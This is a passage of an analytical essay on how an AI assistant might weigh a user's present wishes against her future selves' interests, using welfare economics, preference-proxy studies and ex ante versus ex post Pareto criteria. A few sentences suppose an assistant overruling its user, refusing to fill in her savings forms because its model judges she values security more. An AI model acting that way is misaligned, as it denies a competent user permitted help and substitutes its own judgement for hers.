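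That exception is demanding. Suppose a woman of 30 discounts the future at a constant 3 percent a year, which meets Strotz's condition for sticking to a plan. She then gives a pleasure at 60 about 0.4 of the weight of the same pleasure now. At 60, she would agree with that trade-off only if she gave a pleasure at 30 about 2.5 times the weight of the same pleasure at 60. If she gives it any less, she will wish she had spent less when she was young. Most older selves would therefore object to some of what their younger selves spent, so when the baseline is leaving the savings alone, her objection at 60 to a withdrawal is poor evidence that she lacked self-control at 30.

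### Judging by the first self

The fruit tree example is relevant to the dispute over judging a person's welfare by her earliest self's preferences. Caliendo and Findley quote critics of this practice, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who complained that it has the planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves" and later called this odd. Ariel Rubinstein asked why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare.

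Caliendo and Findley reply that, with enough decision points, holding the later selves to the first self's plan benefits them too, so it doesn't sacrifice them to her. They add that following the plan is less paternalistic than it looks, because the selves would all choose it over acting separately if they could step outside time and coordinate. Nobody can say, though, what else the selves might agree on.

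This answers Gul and Pesendorfer's objection better than it answers Rubinstein's, because the first self's plan can be acceptable to the others, but so can other plans. In the four-day cake example with γ = 0, all the selves would prefer eating 30 percent on day 1 and dividing the rest equally over the remaining days to what she would do if left alone. The self on day 1 also prefers this plan to equal quarters, while the others prefer the quarters. Both plans are Pareto improvements on leaving her alone, but the Pareto criterion doesn't rank one above the other, so anyone who picks equal quarters because the first self wanted them still hasn't answered Rubinstein's objection. Caliendo and Findley suggest finding out how many other plans would pass, to see how arbitrary it is to choose the first self's.

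The model also makes the first self easy to identify. She only plans on day 0, so she has no fruit to tempt her. Real people have no day 0, and their earliest selves are children. An assistant usually meets its user in the middle of her life, and the first self it hears from may be the one who happened to open an account. Mitrouchev and Buonomo, an economist and a philosopher, argue that an account of what it takes for a person to persist through time can inform the question of which self has authority over the others. That leads back to the unresolved disagreement between Parfit and his critics.

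### When an outsider can help every self

Caliendo and Findley assume that the person knows what her later selves will choose. Suppose instead that the woman with the fruit tree has three decision points and wrongly believes she will be patient from tomorrow on. She plans to eat today's fruit unripe and wait for the next one, which she scores at 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. She turns down the commitment plan because it gives her only 1.6, but without it she will actually get 1.4. She would turn it down even if the tree lived longer, because she would always score the future she imagines 0.2 higher than the plan. Caliendo and Findley leave such people out because they find it hard to define the welfare of a self who expects one thing and experiences another.

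Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2021) study both kinds of person. Their outsider is a parent who can bind a child and knows how the child's preferences will change. They prove that if the child foresees the changes correctly, the parent can almost always find a Pareto improvement. One exception is a child whose preferences never change, since he will carry out his own best plan without help. A slight change in the child's preferences would remove any exception. The theorem covers only choices that can vary by small amounts, such as how long to work, and only outcomes in which no self is at the limit of what it can choose. It therefore doesn't cover the all-or-nothing choice about each fruit.

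In one example, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3. Doing a portion $x$ takes $x^2$ hours, so large portions take disproportionately long. He cares about his free time, and he gives past free time the same weight as today's but future free time only half.

| Path | Portions on days 1, 2 and 3 | Day 1 score | Day 2 score | Day 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child left alone | 0.65, 0.78, 1.57 | 46.04 | 57.74 | 68.51 |
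| Highest average score | 0.81, 0.97, 1.22 | 46.13 | 57.66 | 68.92 |
| Highest average with no self worse off | 0.78, 0.83, 1.39 | 46.08 | 57.74 | 68.77 |

Left alone, the child puts off more than half of the work until the last day. A parent who wanted only the highest average would make the self on day 2 worse off. But a milder plan harms none of the selves. The self on day 1 is willing to do more if he knows that the self on day 2 will be made to do more too, and the self on day 3 is glad to have less left to do.

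The theorem guarantees that an improvement exists, but it may be very small. The parent could choose the path that maximizes the smallest gain to any self. In this example, the selves on days 1 and 2 would then each gain the equivalent of about forty seconds of free time, which many parents would not think worth the argument.

The result changes if the child mispredicts his own preferences. Suppose he believes on day 1 that his present bias will vanish overnight. He does 0.6 of the chore and expects to divide the rest equally between the other two days, a path he scores at 46.20. Since he thinks this is the best possible path, any other path the parent announces will disappoint him, and no intervention can satisfy all three selves. This remains true even if he assigns a probability of up to one half to his bias persisting.

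Telling the child the truth also fails the Pareto test. The more he believes it, the further his expected score on day 1 falls, down to 46.04. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis conclude that even a purely informational nudge can fail to be a Pareto improvement, because it disappoints the child. This seems a better reason to distrust the measure than to leave him in ignorance, since an assistant that followed the measure would have to keep quiet whenever its user was happily mistaken about herself.

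The proposed fallback is for the parent to make the largest disappointment as small as possible. In the example, the selves on days 1 and 2 each lose about 0.04 and the self on day 3 gains 0.33. This fails the unanimity test, but by the smallest possible margin.

The difficulty comes from scoring the self on day 1 by what he expects. Left alone, he will do 0.6, then 0.8, then 1.6, and by his own weights that path is worth 46.04, not the 46.20 he expects. Suppose the parent has him do 0.68, 0.82 and 1.5 instead. By the same formulas, his score on day 1 rises from 46.04 to 46.08, on day 2 from 57.72 to 57.74, and on day 3 from 68.44 to 68.62. All three selves do better than if he had been left alone, although the self on day 1 will think he has lost.

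## How a future self's preferences are estimated

The parent in the chore example knew exactly how the child's preferences would change, but no assistant knows this about its user. The savings table's figures for the woman at 60 are invented, so an assistant helping her at 30 would need a proxy instead. A proxy is anything that stands in for an absent self, such as a forecast, a model or another person.

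The unanimity test requires knowing only whether the withdrawal would leave the woman at 60 worse off than the baseline. A proxy for her preferences can therefore be imprecise about how she will feel, as long as it ranks the two outcomes correctly. A wrong ranking would either block a withdrawal she would have been glad of or allow one she would have objected to. Nobody can check the ranking for thirty years, and even then she will have experienced only one of the two outcomes.

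| Proxy | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own forecast | What she knows and can imagine now | What she expects to want |
| Her delayed ratings | Her opinion, given again after she has acted | How her judgement has moved |
| People who made the choice | Their reports, and details that match them to her | How people like her rated the result |
| An idealised self | Her values, fuller information and time to think | What she would want on reflection |
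| A human trustee | What the trustee knows about her | A decision on her behalf |
| A simulated older self | Her personal data and a language model | A conversation with an imagined older self |

### The user's own forecast

Asking the woman is easy, and she knows things about herself that nobody else does. But she is likely to expect her future tastes to be closer to her present ones than they turn out to be, a tendency called projection bias. The usual example is the hungry shopper who buys too much food for the week. Similarly, a 30-year-old who longs to run a business may find it hard to believe that she will ever care much about a pension. People also tend to underestimate how much their values and personality will change, even when they admit how much they have changed already.

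Both errors bias the forecast towards the present self's preferences. If the assistant relies on this forecast, it in effect counts the woman's preferences at 30 twice, and an option may pass the unanimity test even if her future self would not agree to it.

People can be wrong even about what they already do. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected about 141,000 messages from 52 people who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions. Before uploading their chat histories, the participants ranked eight ways of using AI, such as having it decide what they should do or improve text they had written. Only 12 correctly named the one they used most. Asking the AI to make a decision came fourth in their rankings but was the most common use in their messages. A language model classified the messages and sometimes disagreed with human annotators, so classification errors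 may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the participants were describing their own recent behavior, and a woman of 30 has much less evidence when she describes herself at 60.

### Asking the user again

An assistant that stays in touch with its user can ask for her opinion again after she has acted. Developers usually collect feedback on a chatbot's reply before the user has tried the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that collects a user's rating of the reply after the conversation, and a second rating when she opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. The email is only a sign that she may have acted on the advice. The extension covers nine kinds of task, including travel, shopping and homework.

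Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The next table shows how many ratings changed.

| What participants rated | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

About four in five of these changes were for the worse, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.045), and one such result among five measures is not much to rely on. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, yet its p-value was 0.068. That p-value would have been far smaller if the test had counted each rating separately, so the test probably compared participants, and there were only eight.

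The participants' reasons matter more for the present question. One, an estate agent, had confidently told her colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. She lowered her rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe, found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than she expected, although her conversation was not among those rated. Both had learned a new fact, like Strotz's man who cancels his picnic because of the rain, and neither had necessarily changed what she wanted.

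Delayed ratings are therefore good for correcting an earlier self's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of what a later self with different values would prefer. They also come after the action, so if the woman rates the assistant's help two days after emptying her account, her rating can't stop her. Nor can it show how she will feel about the pension in about thirty years. Her rating could improve the advice the next user gets, but for that user it is a report from a similar person rather than from their own future self.

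A person's answer may also change when their preferences have not. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Sessions were up to three days apart and contained 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the comparison was harder.

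Even the lower figure could mislead an assistant that asks only twice. Suppose a user's views never change, but each time she answers she departs from her usual answer with probability $q$, independently of the other times. Her two answers then differ with probability

$$2q(1-q).$$

Suppose a user answers the same yes-or-no question at two different times, and each answer independently has probability $q$ of differing from her usual one. Even if her usual answer hasn't changed, the two answers will differ 11 percent of the time when $q$ is 0.06 and 32 percent of the time when $q$ is 0.20. An assistant that treated every difference as a disagreement between an earlier and a later self would often be mistaking random variation for disagreement. It could ask several times in each period and compare her usual answers, but few people would tolerate being asked about their pension that often.

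Some of the change in the kidney study did look systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and two models of the same person tended to agree slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The steadiest participants relied increasingly on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or getting tired, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

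The same data show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Over about two weeks, Keswani and colleagues collected participants' choices and trained models to predict them for each person. For the 153 participants who were unsteady in both their answers and their fitted models, one common method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. When they trained that method on a single session, its errors for the unsteady group grew significantly over later questions in three of four tests.

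### People who have already made the choice

The woman can't consult herself at 60, but she can talk to 60-year-olds who once put their pensions into a business. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, examines whether an AI system could gather such reports and use them to predict how much a choice will be worth to someone. He assumes that the system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from the available data, so a better model would not solve the problems he finds.

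One difficulty is comparing different people's utility scales. When outcomes are uncertain, a person's utilities have to reflect both the order of the outcomes and how far apart they are, but the scale has no natural zero or unit. If $U$ represents a man's preferences, then $kU + m$ represents them equally well for any number $m$ and any positive $k$. So if his business was worth 8 to him, a woman can't infer from this what hers would be worth to her. To convert his scale into hers, she would need two outcomes whose values she could match on both scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. According to Villiger, such fixed points don't seem to exist.

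Asking people to rate an outcome in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", is easier but less exact. The steps between the words may be unequal, and different people may mean different things by the same words. How much someone likes an outcome is also only part of its value to them.

The unanimity test avoids much of this difficulty because it uses only each person's own ranking. An assistant could ask former business owners whether they would do it again and count the answers without converting anyone's scale. But each owner would be comparing the life he had with one he can only imagine. Those who withdrew their savings may already have been keener on business than those who didn't. Some may also approve because the choice changed them, as Aneri would probably approve of the police once she had joined.

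Other people's reports should be more useful when those people resemble the user more closely. Villiger describes a proposed medical tool, the patient preference predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. A more recent proposal would add the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts, so that the prediction reflected what she wants. Villiger replies that personal data can't predict anything without a generalisation. Watching many baby videos is evidence that someone would value parenthood only if people who watch them tend to value it, and that generalisation has to come from other people's lives. Her own record is enough, however, to predict that she will choose vanilla ice cream again, because she has chosen it many times before.

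The kidney study supports the claim about ice cream. Models trained on one participant's answers predicted that person's remaining choices better than a language model trained on everyone's answers. The language model was GPT-2, which is old and small, so the comparison may understate how well pooled data can predict choices. Each participant had also answered at least 180 similar questions, whereas few people empty a pension account more than once, so there is little personal history from which to predict that decision.

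### What the user would want on reflection

Another proxy is an idealised self, the user as she would be if she had all the relevant information and had thought it over carefully. Using this proxy removes the tiredness and ignorance that spoil ordinary answers. Nobody can observe such a self, so an assistant has to either help the user reflect or guess what she would conclude.

After seeing how they had used AI, 23 of the 52 people who donated their chat histories said they used it more than they would ideally like, while 25 thought the amount was about right. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to leave fewer of their judgements and decisions to it. One had not realised how much she relied on AI to tell her what to think or do. For these people, accurate information about themselves seems to have brought out a wish that their everyday behaviour didn't show. They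 may not have kept to it, though, since Strotz expected people to abandon their resolutions.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people prefer different replies when they have a different goal. They showed 198 raters ten pairs of replies each. One reply in each pair came from an ordinary model, and the other came from the same model after further training to be less directive, leaving more of the interpreting and deciding to the user. Half of the raters chose the reply they preferred, and the rest chose the one they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and reach their own interpretation.

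The first group chose the less directive reply 46 percent of the time, and the second group 53 percent. Both differences from an even split were statistically significant, the second only narrowly (p = 0.048), but the test appears to have treated each rater's ten choices as independent. The second group had also been told to imagine that they wanted to think for themselves, which is different from deciding this after reflection.

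Even so, serving the reflective user requires somebody to decide what her goal is. In a further test, language models chose among three possible goals before replying: working out the answer for oneself, getting a fast answer, or learning something lasting. Three proprietary models chose the fast answer 49 to 58 percent of the time, while four smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, chose it at most 8 percent of the time. The goal attributed to a user's idealised self could therefore depend on which company's assistant she used.

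An idealised self is also not the person who will live with the result. The woman at 30, fully informed and after long thought, might still put her savings into the business. The woman at 60, who will need the pension, may disagree.

### Trustees and simulated selves

A human trustee can ask questions and notice when something is wrong. Relatives already decide for patients who can't decide for themselves. But a trustee may confuse the absent person's wishes with his own, and he knows only as much about her as she has shown him. He may also have an interest in the result, as the woman's brother would if he expected to support her in old age. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis could prove that a parent can help every one of a child's selves because they assumed the parent had none of these problems.

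Supporters of the personalised predictor suggested that it should inform relatives, who would still make the decision. Villiger reports that Schwan went further in 2024, arguing that it might help to justify overruling a patient who is able to decide, if her decision conflicts with her more fundamental commitments. By the same reasoning, an assistant acting as a proxy in the savings example could overrule one of the people it was supposed to represent, refusing to fill in the forms because its model indicated that the woman valued security more than she said she did.

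Developers could try to estimate a future self's preferences by training a language model on someone's personal data, simulating how a choice would change her, and letting her talk to the simulated self. Villiger mentions an existing service, Future You, in which people explore possible futures by chatting with an AI. Its developers stress that it doesn't accurately predict anyone's future self. An assistant can't learn from such a conversation how a woman of 30 will rank the two outcomes, but the conversation might help her take her old age seriously, which would counteract some of her projection bias.

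Villiger doubts that a better simulation would add much. He sees no reason why it should be more useful than talking to someone who was very like the user before becoming a parent, since she has actually had the experience that the simulation imitates. How parenthood changes a person also depends on the child, and the simulation has no information about the child. Similarly, how owning a business changes someone depends on the business, and a simulation of the user as an owner would have to rely on made-up customers.

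A simulation can also become accurate by changing the user. Villiger gives the example of a film service that keeps recommending one kind of film to a user who only moderately enjoys it. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the user's taste may move towards the prediction. A simulated woman of 60 who spoke warmly about financial security every week might have the same effect.

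### Experiences she cannot imagine beforehand

The proxies discussed so far fail because information is missing or distorted. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, the person deciding can't have the information at all. In Villiger's account of her argument, an experience is epistemically transformative if it is a new kind of experience for someone and she could have learned what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it also changes what she values. Becoming a parent is the standard example of both.

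To choose rationally under the usual theory, a person lists the possible outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ of an option, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(o_i)\,u(o_i).$$

Better statistics can improve the probabilities $p(o_i)$, but Paul argues that a person doesn't know the values $u(o_i)$ before becoming a parent, because part of an outcome's value lies in what it is like to live it. The person therefore has no expected value for parenthood to compare with that of staying childless, and can't use the theory to choose between them.

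Villiger concludes that using AI to supply the missing values leads to a dilemma. A prediction can draw on what parenthood was worth to similar people, whose values are not hers, or on her own values, which don't concern parenthood because she hasn't experienced it. Observing what people choose doesn't help either, because those who faced the choice before her didn't know which option was better for them.

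Villiger argues that even if the prediction were accurate, the woman would still be alienated from the decision, because she would be acting on values she couldn't recognise as her own, for the benefit of someone she couldn't imagine being. His argument is a reply to the view that a prediction's source doesn't matter as long as it is accurate. The woman would also still have to decide how much her present preferences should count against her future ones, which no prediction can settle because it isn't a question about what will happen.

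This is a strong argument against letting a forecast make the decision. It is a weaker argument against using one to predict whether a future self will object, because she can object even if she couldn't have imagined doing so at 30. If nine in ten similar people regretted the same choice, an assistant would have good reason to warn its user.

The savings example is only partly like parenthood. An assistant can estimate how the withdrawal will affect the woman's pension, and she can get some idea of living on less by trying it for a few months. Both will find it much harder to foresee how running a business will affect her.

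Some preferences may not exist yet. Villiger also discusses what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better but they are too different to count as equally good. Someone might face such a choice between careers in medicine and philosophy. Chang thinks she can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. Her later behaviour would look as if she had preferred that career all along. Anyone forecasting her preferences at 60 before she commits would have to predict a decision she has not yet made.

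### The Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user from questionnaires, interviews and records of her behaviour. One represents her as she is, and the other as the person she would like to be. The adviser then gives whatever advice it expects to bring her closer to that ideal. In Lang's example, a user staying with a generous host asks whether to eat a meat dish the host has offered. The adviser could give a clear answer to an aspiring vegetarian, but not to one who also hopes to become a more gracious guest.

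Lang accepts that people's ideas of who they want to be change and are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory. He calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she values or aspires to now. Suppose the woman resolved at 25 never to touch her pension and dreams at 30 of being an entrepreneur. An anchored adviser would keep reminding her of the resolution even if she had good reasons for dropping it. An adviser that chased the horizon would help her withdraw the money, then help her put it back if she lost her nerve a month later. It would also follow any values it had talked her into.

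An adviser estimating a future self's preferences has to distinguish a real change of values from a moment of weakness. Lang proposes that it reason with the user rather than decide for her or simply agree with her. It should point out discrepancies between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does, and ask whether she is giving in or has changed her mind. It should not accept a radical change without an equally radical reason, such as a transformative experience. Lang thinks this would require an adviser competent in every area of philosophy, which is a lot to ask. But the adviser would at least ask for the user's reasons, which Keswani and colleagues found missing from records of choices.

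This seems sensible as advice to the woman at 30, but it doesn't represent the woman at 60, because none of Lang's candidates is her. The values the user started with belong to an earlier self, and the aspiring self is only who the present self hopes to become. Someone who hopes at 30 to be fearless may be cautious at 60, and using her hopes to predict her preferences would then mean accepting risks she came to regret. For the unanimity test, the aspiring self is another version of the user's own forecast, with wishful thinking added. Estimating her later preferences can't settle whether her resolution at 25 should bind her anyway, which is a separate question about authority.

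### The proxy in a developer's rules

Companies that build assistants have to take some position on this, even if they don't describe it in terms of selves. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, it wrote that the models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the document has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, so this wording reflects the company's approach at the time rather than a fixed rule.

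This wording implies that the user's own forecast stands in for her future self's preferences. The woman at 30 decides, and the woman at 60 counts only as far as her younger self considers her. An assistant can still improve the forecast by explaining the tax, calculating how much smaller her pension would be and describing what happened to people who did the same, and would then presumably fill in the forms.

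Under a rule to do what the user would endorse on reflection, an assistant would use the idealised self instead. It would have to judge whether the woman's wish for a business would survive careful thought, and it might help her more slowly or suggest withdrawing less. Under a rule to protect her long-term interests whatever she endorsed, it would act as a trustee and could refuse. All three rules are based on concern for the user, but they could lead to three different answers to the same request.

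## Ex ante and ex post agreement

An assistant could know exactly what the woman will want at 60 and still not know whether her business will succeed. If she would be glad if it thrived and sorry if it went bankrupt, the assistant can't apply the unanimity test until someone decides whether to compare the selves' prospects or their results.

### The two criteria in the savings example

Economists call the ways a choice could turn out states of the world. Let $U_t(a,s)$ be how well off self $t$ is if the assistant takes action $a$ and state $s$ occurs, let $p_t(s)$ be the probability she gives to that state, and let $b$ be the baseline. Ex ante agreement means that every self expects to be at least as well off as under the baseline:

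$$\sum_s p_t(s)\,U_t(a,s) \ge \sum_s p_t(s)\,U_t(b,s) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Ex post agreement means that every self is at least as well off in each state:

$$U_t(a,s) \ge U_t(b,s) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } s.$$

An action that passes ex post also passes ex ante, because a self that can't lose in any state can't expect to lose. But one that passes ex ante also passes ex post only if it would pass ex ante whatever the selves believed, even if one of them were certain of the worst state.

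These averages depend on the size of each gap as well as the order, but they don't require comparing one self with another.

Suppose the woman withdraws everything for her business. The invented figures below give each self's gain or loss compared with leaving the savings alone.

| Self | Business succeeds | Business fails |
|---|---|---|
| Woman at 30 | +6 | +2 |
| Woman at 60 | +10 | −20 |

The woman at 30 gains either way, because she wants to try. If the business has a 90 percent chance of success, the woman at 60 can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7, so the plan passes ex ante. It fails ex post, because she loses 20 if the business fails. With a chance of success $p$, she can expect

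$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20,$$

so the break-even chance is two thirds. From there up to anything short of certainty, the two criteria give opposite answers.

Ex ante and ex post judgements differ in how much is known about the state of the world. This is separate from the difference between the woman's judgement at 30, before she has run a business, and her judgement at 60, after she has lived with the result. Those two selves can disagree even when nothing is uncertain. The business could succeed exactly as everyone predicted, and she could still wish at 60 that she had spent those years with her children. Or it could fail, and she could say at 60 that a 90 percent chance was a good bet and she would take it again. Her result would still be −20, but she would agree with the decision ex ante.

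A former business owner who says he regrets his choice may mean either that his gamble turned out badly or that he no longer cares about what he gained.

### What agreement in every state forbids

Ex post agreement fully protects the later self from being worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. But starting a business fails the test whether the chance of success is 50 percent or 99 percent. Buying fire insurance also fails, since a woman whose house never burns down has paid the premiums for nothing. Cancelling insurance she already has fails too, because the house might burn down, so the criterion mostly protects whatever was already in place.

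Combining many good bets doesn't help. Suppose an assistant handles 100 unrelated requests, each with a 99 percent chance of gaining the user 1 and a 1 percent chance of costing her 1. She ends up behind only if more than half of them go wrong, which practically never happens. The series still fails because there is a one in $10^{200}$ chance that all 100 go wrong.

Ignoring any state with a probability below, say, 1 percent would allow a small chance of ruin, however bad the ruin. The verdict would also depend on how finely someone divided the states. A 10 percent chance of failure counts as a single state, but if someone divides it into eleven equally likely kinds of failure, such as a fire, a new competitor or a rise in rent, none of them reaches the threshold.

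Ex ante agreement is more usable. It allows a bet that leaves the woman at 60 worse off, as long as the odds were good enough for her, so she can block bets with poor odds without blocking every bet that might turn out badly. Its weakness is that it relies on probabilities the selves may not agree on.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose the woman asks for a plan tied to next year's house prices. If prices rise, money moves from her pension into her travel fund, and if they fall, it moves the other way. The provider takes a fee in either case. At 30 she is fairly sure prices will rise. The assistant consults older people who remember a crash and expect prices to fall, and it attributes their view to her at 60.

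| Self | State A | State B | Her probability for A | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at 30 | +3 | −5 | 80% | +1.4 |
| Woman at 60 | −5 | +3 | 20% | +1.4 |

Both selves expect to gain, so the plan satisfies the Pareto principle ex ante, but they would not both approve of it if they shared a probability $p$ for state A. The woman at 30 would expect to gain $8p - 5$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.625, and the woman at 60 would expect to gain $3 - 8p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 0.375.

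Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life unchanged. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't fund the bridge just because everyone wants it. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

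The algebra is short. Let act $a$ lead to consequence $c$ if event $E$ happens and to $c'$ if it doesn't, and let act $b$ do the opposite. The expected advantage of $a$ over $b$ is

$$\big(P(E) - P(E^c)\big)\big(U(c) - U(c')\big),$$

where $E^c$ means that $E$ doesn't happen. Someone who thinks $E$ likely and prefers $c$ has two positive factors. Someone who thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $c'$ has two negative ones, so the product is positive again. Under the usual axioms of expected utility, any two people whose probabilities differ at all, and who rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways, will agree like this about infinitely many choices.

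Mongin argues that anyone deciding for others needs reasons, and that those people's preferences alone don't supply any. A decider who considers the reasons behind the preferences finds that these reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, limit the objection to beliefs. They compare two algebraically identical exchanges. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann gives a probability of two thirds to oil costing more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill gives it one third, and they bet a dollar each. The exchanges differ because Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas a preference for apples can't be mistaken.

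Mongin would go further, because he thinks agreement can be spurious even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group supports it for the first result and puts up with the second, while the other group does the reverse. If this agreement counted as spurious, so would many ordinary agreements between selves. The woman might buy a small house in a quiet town. At 30 she likes the low price and puts up with the quiet, and at 60 she likes the quiet and puts up with the small house. Neither self is mistaken, and each gets what she wants on balance, so Gilboa and colleagues seem right not to treat such agreements as spurious.

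### Proposed repairs

Mongin considered counting unanimous preferences only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind them. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, no single expected-utility ranking can combine them and obey even the weak Pareto principle, unless it copies one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The restriction would solve this problem by removing the cases that cause it.

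The restriction also removes most of the cases that matter here, since the selves were counted separately because they value things differently. In the savings example, the woman at 30 would rather have a failed business than none, but at 60 she would not. The restricted principle therefore couldn't recommend the withdrawal, however likely the business was to succeed.

Mongin rejected the restriction for a different reason. He showed that a decision-maker who follows it and maximises expected utility must also accept any unanimous judgement that one event is likelier than another. Such judgements can be predictably wrong. Suppose 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say it is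 probably odd, because the other ball was probably black. If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. The woman's selves at 30 and 60 can't exchange answers, because the younger self can leave the older one a note but can't get a reply.

Economists of the "ex post school" take only the utilities from the people affected and let the decision-maker supply the probabilities. Despite the name, they don't require agreement in every state. An assistant that thought house prices equally likely to rise or fall would calculate an expected loss of 1 for each self and turn the plan down. Mongin objects that these economists don't explain how the decision-maker should arrive at a probability. Critics also point out that no outcome is final. A pension at 60, for example, is itself a gamble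 on how long the woman will live.

Gilboa and colleagues propose keeping each party's own beliefs and adding a condition. One option no-betting Pareto dominates another if everyone affected prefers it by her own beliefs, and if some single probability would also make them all prefer it. The second requirement rules out Ann and Bill's bet but allows ordinary risk-sharing. In their example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it only a 30 percent chance but would invest $1 million for half the profit. The deal would suit both of them even if Barry were as hopeful as Agnes.

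To see how the repairs differ, suppose the woman at 30 gives her business a 60 percent chance of success. The assistant's proxy for her at 60 gives it 90 percent, because it relies too much on owners who did well. The table adds two stricter rules that Gilboa and colleagues discuss. They credit the second to Gayer.

| What the rule requires | Savings plan | House-price plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each self gains by her own beliefs | Passes | Passes |
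| Also, some shared belief suits both | Passes | Fails |
| Also, that belief lies between the two they hold | Passes | Fails |
| Each self gains by either self's beliefs | Fails | Fails |
| Each self gains in every state | Fails | Fails |

The savings plan fails the fourth rule because, at a 60 percent chance of success, the woman at 60 can expect to lose 2.

Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared belief, even one that nobody holds, because when two people disagree, at least one must be wrong and perhaps both are. In another of their examples, Abigail is certain of one state and Bart of another, and each would lose everything in the state the other expects. The condition still allows them to invest together, because both would gain in a third state that neither believes in. This caution makes sense for economists who don't want to forbid voluntary trades, but it would do little to protect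 a later self. A business with a 5 percent chance of success would pass as long as the proxy for the woman at 60 was optimistic enough. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the condition may also be too narrow for people who can't attach definite probabilities to events.

The condition is better at ruling out deals that exploit a disagreement. For exchanges of money, Gilboa and colleagues prove that a bookmaker who sees people accept a deal that fails the condition can design another bet that guarantees the bookmaker a profit, and that these people would accept even if they started out fully insured. The provider of the house-price plan is in much the same position, because it collects a fee whether prices rise or fall.

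Between separate people, there is some reason to let each rely on her own beliefs. Ann, for example, chose her bet and will pay if she loses. The woman at 60 makes no choice, and by then she will know what happened to house prices, so she will never act on the probability the assistant attributes to her now. It makes more sense to calculate both selves' prospects from the best evidence available when she is 30. The house-price plan then fails whatever the evidence is. The drawback is that the assistant may have to overrule the woman's own view of her chances when it works out what her older self can expect.

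### Deciding as one would with full information

Some objections to ex ante agreement remain even when everyone shares the same probabilities. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with considerably impaired sight. The second leaves one with perfect sight and the other with severely impaired sight, and each child is equally likely to get the better outcome.

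| Medicine | State 1 (Adam, Bill) | State 2 (Adam, Bill) | Each child's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

The ex ante Pareto principle favours the second medicine, because both children have better prospects with it. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would be the unlucky one, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that someone who knows she would make the same choice in every state, if she had full information, should make that choice now. They see a similar conflict in a US task force's 2009 advice against routine mammograms for women in their forties. Screening had a slightly negative expected value for each woman, but would have helped the few with undiagnosed cancer.

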